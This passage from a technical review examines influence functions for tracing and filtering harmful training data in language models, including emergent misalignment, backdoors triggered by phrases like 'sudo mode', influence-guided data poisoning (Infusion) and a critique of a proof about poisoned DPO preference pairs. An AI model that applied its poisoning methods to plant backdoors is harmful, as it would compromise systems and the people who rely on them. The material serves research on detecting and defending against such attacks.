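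On a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, the shortcut did best. Fine-tuning a base model on the English part of the dataset raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same ability score and an evil rating of 0.8. Kowal and colleagues thus found that influence can rank harmful data, but that a method that needs far less computation can sometimes rank it better.

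### When filtering does no better than chance

Filtering worked much less well for chatbots' everyday habits. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee took a version of OLMo 3 7B from before its final training as an assistant and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. They chose seven habits that distinguished the fine-tuned model, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC and several other methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

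Refusal was the only habit that clearly fell more than it did after random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing the top 10% of documents didn't stop the model from validating people's feelings.

A further experiment suggests why. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and most of the habits still appeared, though refusal did not. They suspect that the model had already learned an assistant-like character earlier in training and that almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings it out. If so, no small set of examples is responsible for the habits, and even perfectly accurate influence scores would be small and spread evenly over the data. Removing the top-scoring tenth would then do little to weaken the habits, so a filter's failure doesn't by itself show that the ranking was wrong.

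In a control experiment, however, the ranking itself was poor. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, so they knew which data caused the misalignment. Each method then chose half of the examples to remove.

| How the examples for removal were chosen | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
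| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the method based on activation changes, but misalignment remained twice as high. It must have missed many of the more damaging examples, which are the ones it should have found.

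This seems to contradict the results for career advice, where EK-FAC was good at finding the damaging examples. The difference may be partly due to the behaviour measure. Paulo and colleagues contrasted bad answers with good ones, which removes much of what the answers have in common. A measure based only on how likely the bad answers are can favour training examples that share the answers' topic or style. The two experiments also differed in their training data, starting models and questions, so the cause remains uncertain.

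### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

Deletion is only one way to change an example. Luo and colleagues compared three interventions on the same data in their study of abstention. They measured abstention as the average log-probability of abstaining in reply to 300 unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data for four models of one to seven billion parameters, then selected the examples with the most positive and most negative scores.

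One example with a positive score was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer explaining that a fictional character doesn't have one. An example with a negative score was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with an answer that compared them confidently.

The researchers changed 2.5% of the data at a time. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the answers while keeping the questions. After each change, they retrained from the same base model, with the examples in the same order.

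The influence formula predicts the effect of deleting training examples or doubling their weight. If the scores are right, the model should abstain more often after training with double weight on the positive examples or without the negative ones. But the effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Trying other weights didn't reveal a consistent relationship between the weight of the examples and how often the model abstained.

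Replacing the selected answers with abstentions worked much better. The table shows how often each model then abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | No change | Random examples | Most positive scores | Most negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

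Rewriting influential examples always had more effect than rewriting random ones, though the margin was small for Gemma with the negative examples. The models also abstained more often on questions they should have answered. The extra abstentions were concentrated on the kinds of question the researchers had used to compute influence, so the intervention did more than make the models generally reluctant to answer.

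The same pattern appeared when Luo and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The unmodified model had a safety score of 84.1% on one standard test. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have increased refusal lowered the score to 81.6%, and doubling the weight of those that should have reduced it raised the score to 86.3%, both the opposite of what was predicted. But deleting random examples also lowered the score, to 80.6%, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. Rewriting the answers in the examples with positive influence scores so that they complied with requests lowered the safety score to 41.6%, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 63.1%.

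These results only partly support influence functions. The examples at both ends of the ranking concern the behaviour, so changing what they teach has a large effect. But the sign of an example's score was a poor guide to whether the original example encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In a comparison of selection methods on the smallest model, ranking examples by the absolute value of their influence did nearly as well as using the signed scores. Both did better than gradient dot products, TRAK or choosing the examples with the highest loss.

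Paulo and colleagues did find that the two ends of the ranking had opposite effects. They removed eight times as large a share of the data and averaged over 12 runs, which makes a modest effect much easier to detect. All their examples were also bad advice that could contribute to the behaviour, whereas most instruction data is unrelated to abstention. Deleting 2.5% of a large mixed dataset may have a real effect that is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in training.

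### How much does the behaviour change?

Much of this work can't test whether influence scores predict the size of an effect correctly, because the scores have no meaningful scale. Sindlinger and colleagues divide each gradient by its length before comparing it with others, and Paulo and colleagues do the same for their gradient-similarity scores. This prevents a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it discards information about how far each example would move the model. The best evidence on size comes from MAGIC, whose predictions for small random subsets were close to the results of retraining.

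For larger interventions, even correct individual scores would not add up to the right total. In the career-advice experiments, fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate by about 40 percentage points. If every example contributed equally and the contributions added up, removing a random fifth of the data would lower the rate by about 8 points, but it changed almost nothing. By the same reasoning, training on a random 5% of the data should have raised the rate by about 2 points, but it made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did. A single pass through 1% of the data was too little to have much effect.

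The behaviour therefore rises steeply with the first few hundred examples and then levels off. An influence score measures the slope at one point on this curve, the base point. At the fully trained model, the slope is close to zero for a typical example, so the scores may correctly predict that removing some of the data will do little, but they can't predict the effect of removing nearly all of it.

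Even the sign of an example's influence can depend on the base point. Removing the least influential fifth of the career advice increased misalignment, so those examples were reducing it in the full dataset. But when Paulo and colleagues trained the original, well-behaved model on low-influence examples alone, it still became misaligned. In the full dataset, these examples may reduce misalignment by diluting the effect of worse ones. A negative score therefore doesn't prove that an example is harmless.

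### What the top-ranked examples explain

Ranking training examples by influence doesn't necessarily explain why some do more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each piece of bad advice for qualities such as wrongness, potential harm, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about what makes some examples worse than others.

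Training on the least influential fifth of the data also lowered the model's rate of bad answers about careers from about 95% to just under 80%. Part of the explanation may therefore be that some influential examples are simply more effective at training the model to give bad career advice, with no special connection to harmful behaviour in general.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested explanations more directly by creating a case where they knew the right answer in advance. From a large collection of text, they removed every sentence in which an automatic parser found a particular grammatical construction. They then trained one model on the full text and another on the remaining text. If only the model trained on the full text learned the construction, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

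They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. One set of pairs used words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. For example, "I'm not playing anymore" is correct but "I'm playing anymore" is not. Training without the relevant sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy on these pairs from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

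The researchers scored each of five million sampled sentences by how much more it influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. In most tests, sentences with the construction scored higher on average than the rest. But the proportion of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the construction varied widely. With the best method, it was 86% for sentences of the form "There are few cars", about half for words like "anymore" and for a rule about questions, and only 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". For reflexives, a standard search method that only matches words got 100%. K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods for grammar, and plain gradient similarity was the worst.

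Most of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by William Dai and colleagues that tested the effect of such indirect evidence on 15 grammatical constructions. Removing the most influential sentences that didn't contain the construction in question lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

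Explanations were worse for facts. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. For a model trained on Wikipedia, this lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in the text only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Most of the facts the model knew evidently did not depend on those sentences.

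For the 261 facts that the model did lose, only 19% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC contained both names, and 66% contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably scored highly because dividing each gradient by its length gives very short texts more weight. The models may learn facts partly by picking up which names are common, in which case the sentences with a single name are part of the cause. But a person reading them would struggle to see how the model learned from them that Paris is the capital of France. The study used one training run per setting, and its models were fairly small, so larger ones might give different results.

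Kowal and colleagues found a similar problem with emergent misalignment. They asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge, and it recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training examples by subject, using features that another network had extracted from a language model's activations, and added up the influence of each group. Subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking scored highest under ordinary influence. Under Concept Influence, the highest-scoring subjects were historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the bad half of the data.

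The legal examples may well have made that exact reply more likely, since it contained legal language. If so, the ordinary influence result was correct but didn't address the question of interest. The groups ranked highest by Concept Influence have sinister themes, but this is less surprising because the researchers chose the direction v to represent evil. Their better evidence is that removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the model's behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence.

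### Finding poisoned data and creating it

Someone who discovers a backdoor usually has at least one input that triggers it and wants to find the training examples responsible. Li and colleagues tested how well influence methods find them, using chat models that produced harmful replies after phrases such as "sudo mode". When the training data contained a single trigger, the influence methods ranked an example with that trigger first in 72% to 82% of cases. With five different triggers, this fell to between 16% and 43%, while ranking by representation similarity still succeeded in at least 95% of cases. The influence methods often separated poisoned examples from clean ones but were poor at separating one backdoor from another.

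Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, found that ordinary EK-FAC scores were also unreliable for image classifiers, identifying only a few of the poisoned images and wrongly flagging many clean ones. They instead looked at how the scores changed when they broke the link between an image and the poison. They took one image that the classifier got wrong because of the poisoning, gave it a random label, and blurred, rotated or recoloured it. They then recomputed the influence of every training image and repeated the process with other alterations.

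The influence of the poisoned images drops sharply almost every time, while the influence of clean images shows no clear trend. The method therefore flags a training image only if its influence falls past a threshold under nearly all the alterations. Subtracting one score from another also removes much of the influence due to general resemblance, as the contrasts did in the experiments on grammar and bad advice.

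The researchers tested the method against three kinds of poisoning on standard collections of small photographs. In most cases, they poisoned between 0.25% and 1% of the training images. After flagging the suspicious images, they either retrained without them or used a faster method to remove their effect. *Δ-Influence* removed the poisoning more successfully than the five other detection methods they tried, in every setting. All these tests used images, and it's not obvious what the text equivalent of rotating or blurring an image would be.

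Finding nearly all the poisoned examples matters because a partial clean-up may achieve nothing. The paper cites an experiment by Shashwat Goel and colleagues in which retraining without a random half of the poisoned images failed to remove even a simple backdoor, while retraining without any of them succeeded. For a backdoor that needs only a few hundred examples to form, adding up individual influence scores would wrongly suggest that removing half of the poisoned examples would halve the effect.

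IF-Guide, a method that Zachary Coalson and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses influence to prevent harmful behaviour instead of tracing it afterwards. It finds toxic passages in a language model's training data and suppresses their effect during training. It typically needs a larger set of known bad outputs than the single example that Δ-Influence requires.

An attacker can use the same formula to create poisoned data. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, used influence to select existing training examples and make small edits that should push the model towards a chosen behaviour. The edited data need not contain examples of that behaviour. *Infusion* extends Koh and Liang's attack on their classifier of dogs and fish, but trains the whole network on the edited data instead of just the top layer.

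The method was reliable for images. The researchers trained a small network on 45,000 photographs, then edited 100 of them and repeated the last of ten passes through the data. They ran 2,000 experiments, each with a different combination of test image and wrong class. The probability of the wrong class rose every time, by an average of 23 percentage points, and the network chose that class in 37% of cases, up from 10%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the direction given by the influence formula. Data edited for one type of network sometimes affected another type, but usually less strongly.

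All 2,000 experiments succeeded, which is good evidence that influence can predict the direction of a change in a small image network over a short stretch of training. The effect generally shrank when the researchers repeated more of the training, which agrees with how influence predictions faded in Schioppa and colleagues' experiments.

The results for language models were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with eight million parameters on short children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another. They edited 100 stories and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The probability of the chosen animal rose more than that of the other animals, so the edits had a specific effect. However, the model's top prediction changed in only about 0.1% of the places they tested.

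The researchers suggest several reasons, including less accurate influence estimates, a smaller share of edited data and the difficulty of making tiny changes to words. In separate experiments with models that had learned a simple cipher, the edits mostly strengthened tendencies the models already had. The edits could not change a correct answer when the model was confident in it. The researchers conclude that there is no good evidence that such edits would survive full pretraining or the further training that usually follows.

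## The form of an influence argument about an attack

An influence argument is meant to cover every attack that meets its premises, whereas retraining shows what one intervention did to one attack. Anyone making an influence argument therefore has to specify the behaviour, the change in training and the model at which they take the derivatives.

### What the argument must specify

The behaviour measure A gives the strength of the attack. For a backdoor, it could be the average log-probability of the planted reply on prompts with the trigger, minus the same average on prompts without it. A model that gave the planted reply to every prompt would score zero.

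The poison loss P is the loss on the poisoned examples, and the intervention loss C is whatever the intervention adds to the training loss. For extra clean data, C is the loss on those data. For stronger regularisation, it is the penalty on large parameters. Training minimises

R(θ) + pP(θ) + cC(θ),

where R is the loss on everything else, p is the weight of the poison and c is the strength of the intervention. H is the Hessian of this whole sum. If a training run has a fixed number of steps, extra clean data also takes steps away from the poison, so the intervention lowers p as well as raising c. An argument that varies only c doesn't cover this.

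The base point is the trained model at which one evaluates the gradients and the Hessian. It could be the clean model, where p is zero, or the poisoned one. The last part of the argument is its claim, which may concern only the sign of the change in A ("more clean data lowers A") or also its size ("doubling the clean data halves A"). Claims about size need much stronger premises.

### Weakening the attack and weakening the poison

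The direct effect of an intervention is the rate at which A changes as c rises while the poison stays the same:

direct effect = −∇AᵀH⁻¹∇C.

This is the ordinary influence formula, with C in place of the loss on one example. The interaction is the rate at which the poison's influence, −∇AᵀH⁻¹∇P, changes as c rises. A defender who must train on a given dataset mostly cares about the direct effect, while the interaction matters more to someone who wants to know whether an attacker would now need more poisoned examples.

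The two can differ even in the model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Let the 10 be the poison and let A be the estimate, which is 4. The influence of the 10 on A is +6. Now add clean examples that all equal 4. They match the current estimate, so their direct effect on A is zero, but they make the estimate harder to move, which reduces the influence of the 10. Once their total weight equals that of the original four numbers, the influence of the 10 has fallen from 6 to 3.

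If the clean examples equal −5 instead, the intervention weakens the attack even though it makes the poison more potent. The direct effect of the clean examples is −9, so they lower the estimate, moving it away from the poison. The interaction is +3 because the estimate is now farther from 10. The gradient of a squared loss grows with distance, so each bit of extra weight on the 10 raises the estimate by more than before.

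### Deriving the interaction

The interaction follows from the standard influence formula by differentiation, and it inherits all of that formula's assumptions. As c rises, the trained parameters move by −H⁻¹∇C per unit of c. The poison's influence is a product of ∇A, H⁻¹ and ∇P, and all three can change along the way. The product rule gives

interaction = ∇AᵀH⁻¹H′H⁻¹∇P + ∇AᵀH⁻¹(∇²P)H⁻¹∇C + ∇CᵀH⁻¹(∇²A)H⁻¹∇P.

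The part with H′ comes from the change in curvature. H′ is the rate at which the Hessian changes with c. The Hessian changes because C adds its own curvature, ∇²C, and because the parameters move to a point where the other losses may curve differently. The part with ∇²P comes from the change in the poison gradient, since the intervention can make the model fit the poisoned examples better or worse. The part with ∇²A comes from the change in the behaviour gradient, since A may be more sensitive to the parameters at the new point.

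If all the losses are quadratic, their curvature is the same everywhere, so H′ is just ∇²C. If A is also linear in the parameters, ∇²A is zero. The interaction then reduces to

∇AᵀH⁻¹(∇²C)H⁻¹∇P + ∇AᵀH⁻¹(∇²P)H⁻¹∇C.

For the clean examples at −5, the change in curvature contributes −6 and the change in the poison gradient contributes +9, which add up to the +3 above. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* differentiates the trained parameters twice with respect to the data weights and obtains the same curvature and gradient terms.

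The interaction is the second derivative of A with respect to both weights, so exchanging P and C does not change it. It is therefore also the rate at which the poison changes the direct effect of the intervention.

With one parameter and ∇C = 0, clean data that adds curvature weakens the poison, because the same poison then moves the parameter less. With two parameters, it can strengthen the poison. Suppose that A = x + y, that the curvature is 1 in both directions, and that a unit of poison moves x by +2 and y by −1, so that A rises by 1. If clean data adds curvature only along x, it reduces the +2 and weakens the poison. If it adds curvature only along y, it reduces the −1, which was offsetting part of the rise in A, and so strengthens the poison. Knowing that ∇²C has no negative eigenvalues is therefore not enough to determine whether clean data weakens or strengthens the poison, because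 the answer also depends on the directions in which the clean data adds curvature.

### Exact interactions in linear regression

In least-squares regression, one can compare the formula with exact results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out what happens to a prediction when one removes two examples, i and j. Up to a constant factor, the quadratic formula above gives their cross term:

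hᵢⱼ x*ᵀN⁻¹(xᵢrⱼ + xⱼrᵢ).

Here x* is the input for the prediction, N is the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs, and r is the error on each example. The cross-leverage hᵢⱼ is how much the prediction for one example changes when the observed value of the other rises by one. If hᵢⱼ is zero, the effect of removing both examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Poisoned examples that share a trigger are unlikely to have zero cross-leverage. Hu and colleagues also considered k identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, and showed that removing them all has

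k(1 − h) / (1 − kh)

times the effect of removing one. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, removing five has about 8 times the effect of removing one, while removing all ten has 91 times the effect. The remaining copies hold the fit in place until almost all of them have gone. A backdoor in a neural network is not a least-squares fit, but a trigger that hardly any clean example contains creates a similar situation, and this may be part of the reason why removing half of the poisoned images in Goel and colleagues' experiment achieved nothing.

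Statisticians call a related problem masking. In the definition that Roberts, Zheng and Martin give in *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression*, a masked observation turns out to be influential only after one or more others have gone. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show how this arises for a single regression coefficient. Removing a set S lowers the coefficient by exactly

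(sum of xr over S) / (sum of x² over the remaining examples),

where r is now the observed value minus the prediction. The top and the bottom are both simple sums, but their ratio isn't. In an example with five points, the most influential single point is not among the three whose joint removal changes the slope most.

The rescaled influence of Rubinstein and Hopkins is also a simple sum over examples. Their theorem guarantees that this sum is close to a full Newton step only if the curvatures of different examples overlap little, and even then the error bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed. Removing many copies of one trigger is close to the worst case for this theorem.

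### Interactions in other models

Outside least squares, researchers have tested parts of the interaction separately. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) added a correction for the curvature of the removed group, assuming that third derivatives of the loss are small. When they removed half the training data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by over 55%. In deep networks, neither the corrected nor the ordinary estimates were good.

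Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, kept the curvature of A instead. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, including a ResNet, by removing groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch. Their correction improved the rank correlation with the true effect in every case, by as much as 0.67. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction as well made little difference or made the estimates much worse. This is decent evidence that the behaviour-gradient part of the interaction is useful in networks, but there is much less evidence for the other parts. These tests measured behaviour by the loss on test data, which is strongly curved. Heo and colleagues' correction would be zero for an A that is linear in the parameters.

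They also showed that ignoring interactions can make selection worse than random. They selected 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Choosing the examples with the best individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection, because high-scoring examples tend to be redundant. Including the interactions raised the average to 66.9.

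### The choice of base point

Adding another 3 to the numbers 1, 2 and 3 raises their mean. If the poisoned 10 is already in the set, the mean is 4, and adding another 3 lowers it. The direct effect changes sign because the base point is different. A proof that clean data suppresses a behaviour in the poisoned model therefore does not establish its effect in the clean model, or vice versa.

The poison's influence also depends heavily on the base point. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained networks on 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks classified every zero in the test set as an airplane. Networks trained without the 150 images misclassified the zeros about half the time. Yet influence functions ranked frogs as the most influential images for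 a test zero.

The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was usually several orders of magnitude smaller than on the clean images, and their gradients were tiny too. Slightly changing the weight on one zero would therefore hardly affect the poisoned model, but the zeros may still have contributed a lot to the attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd found the poison far more reliably after they divided each gradient by its length, though the resulting scores can't support an argument about the size of an effect.

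The base point also matters within a single training run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network to list the properties of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. The example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow" during the earlier stage and hindered it during the later one. Retraining without "dog" gave the same pattern, and leaving an example out for a short period did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked. An argument based only on the final model could therefore get the sign of an example's influence wrong for the period when a backdoor formed.

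### From a local direction to a finite change

If its premises hold, an influence proof shows that A starts to fall, or rise, as c increases from its value at the base point, but not how far this continues. When the clean examples all equal 4, the influence of the 10 is 6/(1 + c), which starts at 6 and initially falls at a rate of 6 per unit of c. At that rate it would reach zero at c = 1 and then go negative, but it is actually 3 at c = 1 and never reaches zero.

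One way to get a result for a finite change in training is to bound the error of the linear approximation, as the work on the infinitesimal jackknife does. Another is to prove that the premises hold at every model along the path. The total change in A is the integral of the direct effect over c, so if the direct effect is negative along the whole path, the intervention lowers A, however large the intervention is. Proving this is much harder than checking one base point, because the gradients and the Hessian change along the path.

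An experiment can measure a finite interaction with four kinds of training run: one with neither the poison nor the intervention, one with each alone, and one with both. The interaction is

A(both) − A(intervention only) − A(poison only) + A(neither).

The sign of the interaction can depend on how one measures the behaviour. Suppose that the log-odds of the planted reply are −4 in the clean model, that poison adds 4 and that clean data subtracts 2, whether or not the other is present. The interaction in log-odds is zero. But poison raises the probability of the planted reply from 1.8% to 50% without the clean data, and only from 0.2% to 12% with it, so the clean data seems to make the poison much weaker. The direct effect has the same sign on both scales. An interaction proved for log-odds or log-probabilities may not hold for probabilities, and is even less certain to hold for the attack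 success rate. If a model always gives its most likely reply, raising the log-probability of the planted reply doesn't change the output until that reply becomes the most likely one.

An influence argument describes exact minima of the loss. To use a proof to predict the outcome of a real training run, we also need evidence that the run behaves like the idealised model.

### An additive account of poisoning

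Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, used an influence argument to design a filter for poisoned pairs of images and text. They count an attack as successful if adding the poison to the clean data raises A by at least some amount κ, with the same training randomness in both runs. They then write the increase as

ΔA = ρ + ε Σ I(z),

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and z runs over the patterns that poisoned examples share, such as a trigger. I(z) is the combined first-order contribution of the examples with pattern z, and the remainder ρ contains everything else, including interactions.

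They assume that ρ is smaller in absolute value than κ, so that it can't make the attack succeed by itself. If there are m patterns, at least one of them must then have

I(z) ≥ (κ − |ρ|) / (εm).

For instance, if success requires an increase of 0.5, the remainder is 0.1, and 1% of the data are poisoned with two patterns, at least one pattern must contribute 20 or more. A small amount of poison must therefore have a strong effect in a common direction. Li and colleagues point out that two examples' gradients in a layer reinforce each other when the layer represents the examples similarly and both examples push its output in the same direction. They therefore look for repeated phrases and for unusual relationships between images and their text.

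I(z) uses plain gradients without the inverse Hessian, so it may have the wrong sign for a long training run. The remainder, ρ, is a larger gap. Suppose an attack needs the model both to recognise a trigger, with strength a, and to have learned a harmful response, with strength b, so that A = ab. Both strengths start at zero, and one set of examples raises a to 1 while another raises b to 1. Neither set changes A alone, and both have a first-order influence of zero, but together they raise A to 1, and ρ accounts for the whole increase.

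The assumption about ρ excludes such attacks but is not evidence that they are rare. One example may be Clarke and colleagues' model, which answered in German only after they had added clean data. An additive account also explains interventions poorly. If the contributions I(z) stay fixed, more clean data can only dilute the poison by lowering ε. Any other effect has to come from a change in I(z) or ρ, and the equation doesn't specify how either changes.

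Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, and in 13 of the set-ups the attack measure after retraining was at most 1%. It failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it removed data even when there was no poison. The filter never computes I(z) or ρ, so its success supports its choice of features but doesn't test the assumption about the remainder.

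## A proof about poisoned preference data

Developers often train chatbots on preferences, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. An attacker who can tamper with these pairs can label harmful answers as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger is usually a fixed word, and the resulting backdoor works less well when a prompt contains only something similar. One attack instead used a family of triggers, angry remarks attached to violent requests, so that the model would also react to angry remarks it had never seen in training.

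Some sets of poisoned pairs were much better at this than others. The designers grouped similar remarks and used the most central one from each group, which worked better than random remarks. They explained the difference with a formal proposition about influence.

### Direct preference optimisation

The proposition concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced to train a language model on preference pairs without first building a separate model of human preferences. Let z be a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The margin is the difference between their log-probabilities under the model π:

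m(z) = log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x).

DPO compares this with the margin m_ref(z) in a frozen copy of the model from before the preference training. The loss on the pair is

ℓ(z) = −log σ(s), where s = β(m(z) − m_ref(z)).

Here σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) lies between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. At the start of training s is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the margin rises by 10, s becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

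The derivative of −log σ(s) with respect to s is −(1 − σ(s)), and s depends on the parameters only through the margin. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is

∇ℓ(z) = −β(1 − σ(s)) φ(z), where φ(z) = ∇m(z).

The vector φ(z) is the direction in parameter space that most steeply increases the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The factor 1 − σ(s) is close to 1 when the model strongly favours the wrong answer and close to 0 when it has learned the pair well. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could make a language model degenerate.

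### The influence of a poisoned pair

Now let z be a poisoned pair and z′ a test pair with an unseen trigger, both with the harmful answer marked as preferred. Let A be minus the loss on z′, so that A rises as the model comes to favour the harmful answer. The base point is the model after clean preference training. The influence of z on A is then ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and inserting the DPO gradients gives

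β²(1 − σ(s′))(1 − σ(s)) φ(z′)ᵀH⁻¹φ(z).

The attack's designers treat everything in front of φ(z′) as a constant. They then average over the poisoned pairs and over the whole family of triggers, and conclude that success on unseen triggers depends mainly on

the average of φ(z′)ᵀH⁻¹φ(z).

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies influence to DPO in a similar way to find useful training pairs. It cautions that a high score indicates good data only if the validation pairs represent what the model should learn.

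The rest of the argument connects this average to the choice of remarks. Similar remarks have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The designers assume that similar embeddings imply similar gradients, and infer that the gradients' dot products, and therefore the influence, are larger. The central remark of a group is the closest on average to the others, so it should have the most influence on that group. Adding up the influence on each group should then give the influence on the whole family.

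### The minimum and the sigmoid factors

The derivation assumes that the clean model is at an exact minimum with a positive definite Hessian, so the loss curves upwards in every direction. For DPO, such a minimum may not exist. The loss on a pair keeps falling as s grows but never reaches zero, so a network that can rank every pair correctly can keep lowering the loss by enlarging all the margins. In the experiments, the preference training was a single pass through the data. With damping, the formula can still describe a small push on the existing model, as the PBRF does, but that is a narrower claim than one about retraining.

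The premise does hold in a simpler model that Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed. In their log-linear model, the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features minus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. That term cancels out of the margin, so φ(z) is just the difference between the two answers' features and stays constant during training. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², where θ_ref are the reference model's parameters, the Hessian of the summed loss is

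H = λI + β² Σ σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ.

Every eigenvalue of H is at least λ, so H has an inverse and there is exactly one minimum. In a real language model, φ(z) changes as the parameters change, so this guarantee no longer holds.

Treating the sigmoid factors as constants is less of a problem than it seems. Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *DPOison-VL* that s is zero for every pair at the start of DPO, so the factor in front of φ(z) is exactly β/2. The factors then start to differ between pairs, but clean preference training mostly teaches the model to refuse violent requests, so s should be negative for pairs that favour the harmful answer. If so, 1 − σ(s) lies between ½ and 1, and the product of two such factors varies by at most a factor of four. Since the factors are positive, they can't change the sign of any single pair's influence, though they can change the sign of an average over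 positive and negative influences.

However, the factors shrink as the model learns the poison. A pair's factor falls from 0.95 when s is −3 to 0.05 when s is 3. A well-learned pair therefore has little influence left, like the handwritten zeros that Hammoudeh and Lowd studied. The derivation assumes that the poison has a tiny weight. If it did, the model would stay close to the clean base point and the shrinkage would hardly matter. The designers concede that the real weight is much larger. They poisoned 1% or 10% of the pairs, which was enough to change most of the model's answers to triggered prompts.

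If an attack only swaps the labels of existing pairs, one can calculate the poison's contribution without the approximation. The original pair contributes a gradient of −β(1 − σ(s))φ(z), and the swapped pair contributes +βσ(s)φ(z), so the swap changes the gradient by βφ(z), with no sigmoid factor. Yang and colleagues prove that in the log-linear model this shift is the same at all parameter values. The shortcut doesn't apply to the attack with angry remarks, because that attack also changes the prompts.

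### From similar remarks to larger influence

The designers express the link between embeddings and gradients as a smoothness condition. Within a group of similar remarks, they assume that

‖φ(z₁) − φ(z₂)‖ ≤ L‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖,

where f gives the embedding and L is a constant. But f encodes only the prompt, whereas φ also depends on the two answers. If two pairs have the same prompt and different answers, the right side is zero and the condition would force their gradients to be identical. The condition needs an embedding that includes the answers, or it has to apply to gradients averaged over many answers.

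A poison gradient closer to the target gradient also doesn't necessarily have a larger dot product with it, because the dot product grows with length. If the target gradient has length 1, a poison gradient of length 3 in the same direction is farther from it than one of length 1, but its dot product with the target is three times as large.

The step from a larger dot product to a larger influence is wrong for a different reason. Suppose the target gradient is φ(z′) = (1, 1) and the inverse Hessian has 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal, so the first direction is flat and the second is steep.

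| Poison gradient φ(z) | Dot product with target | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 6.08 |
| (−1, 3) | 2 | −9.7 |

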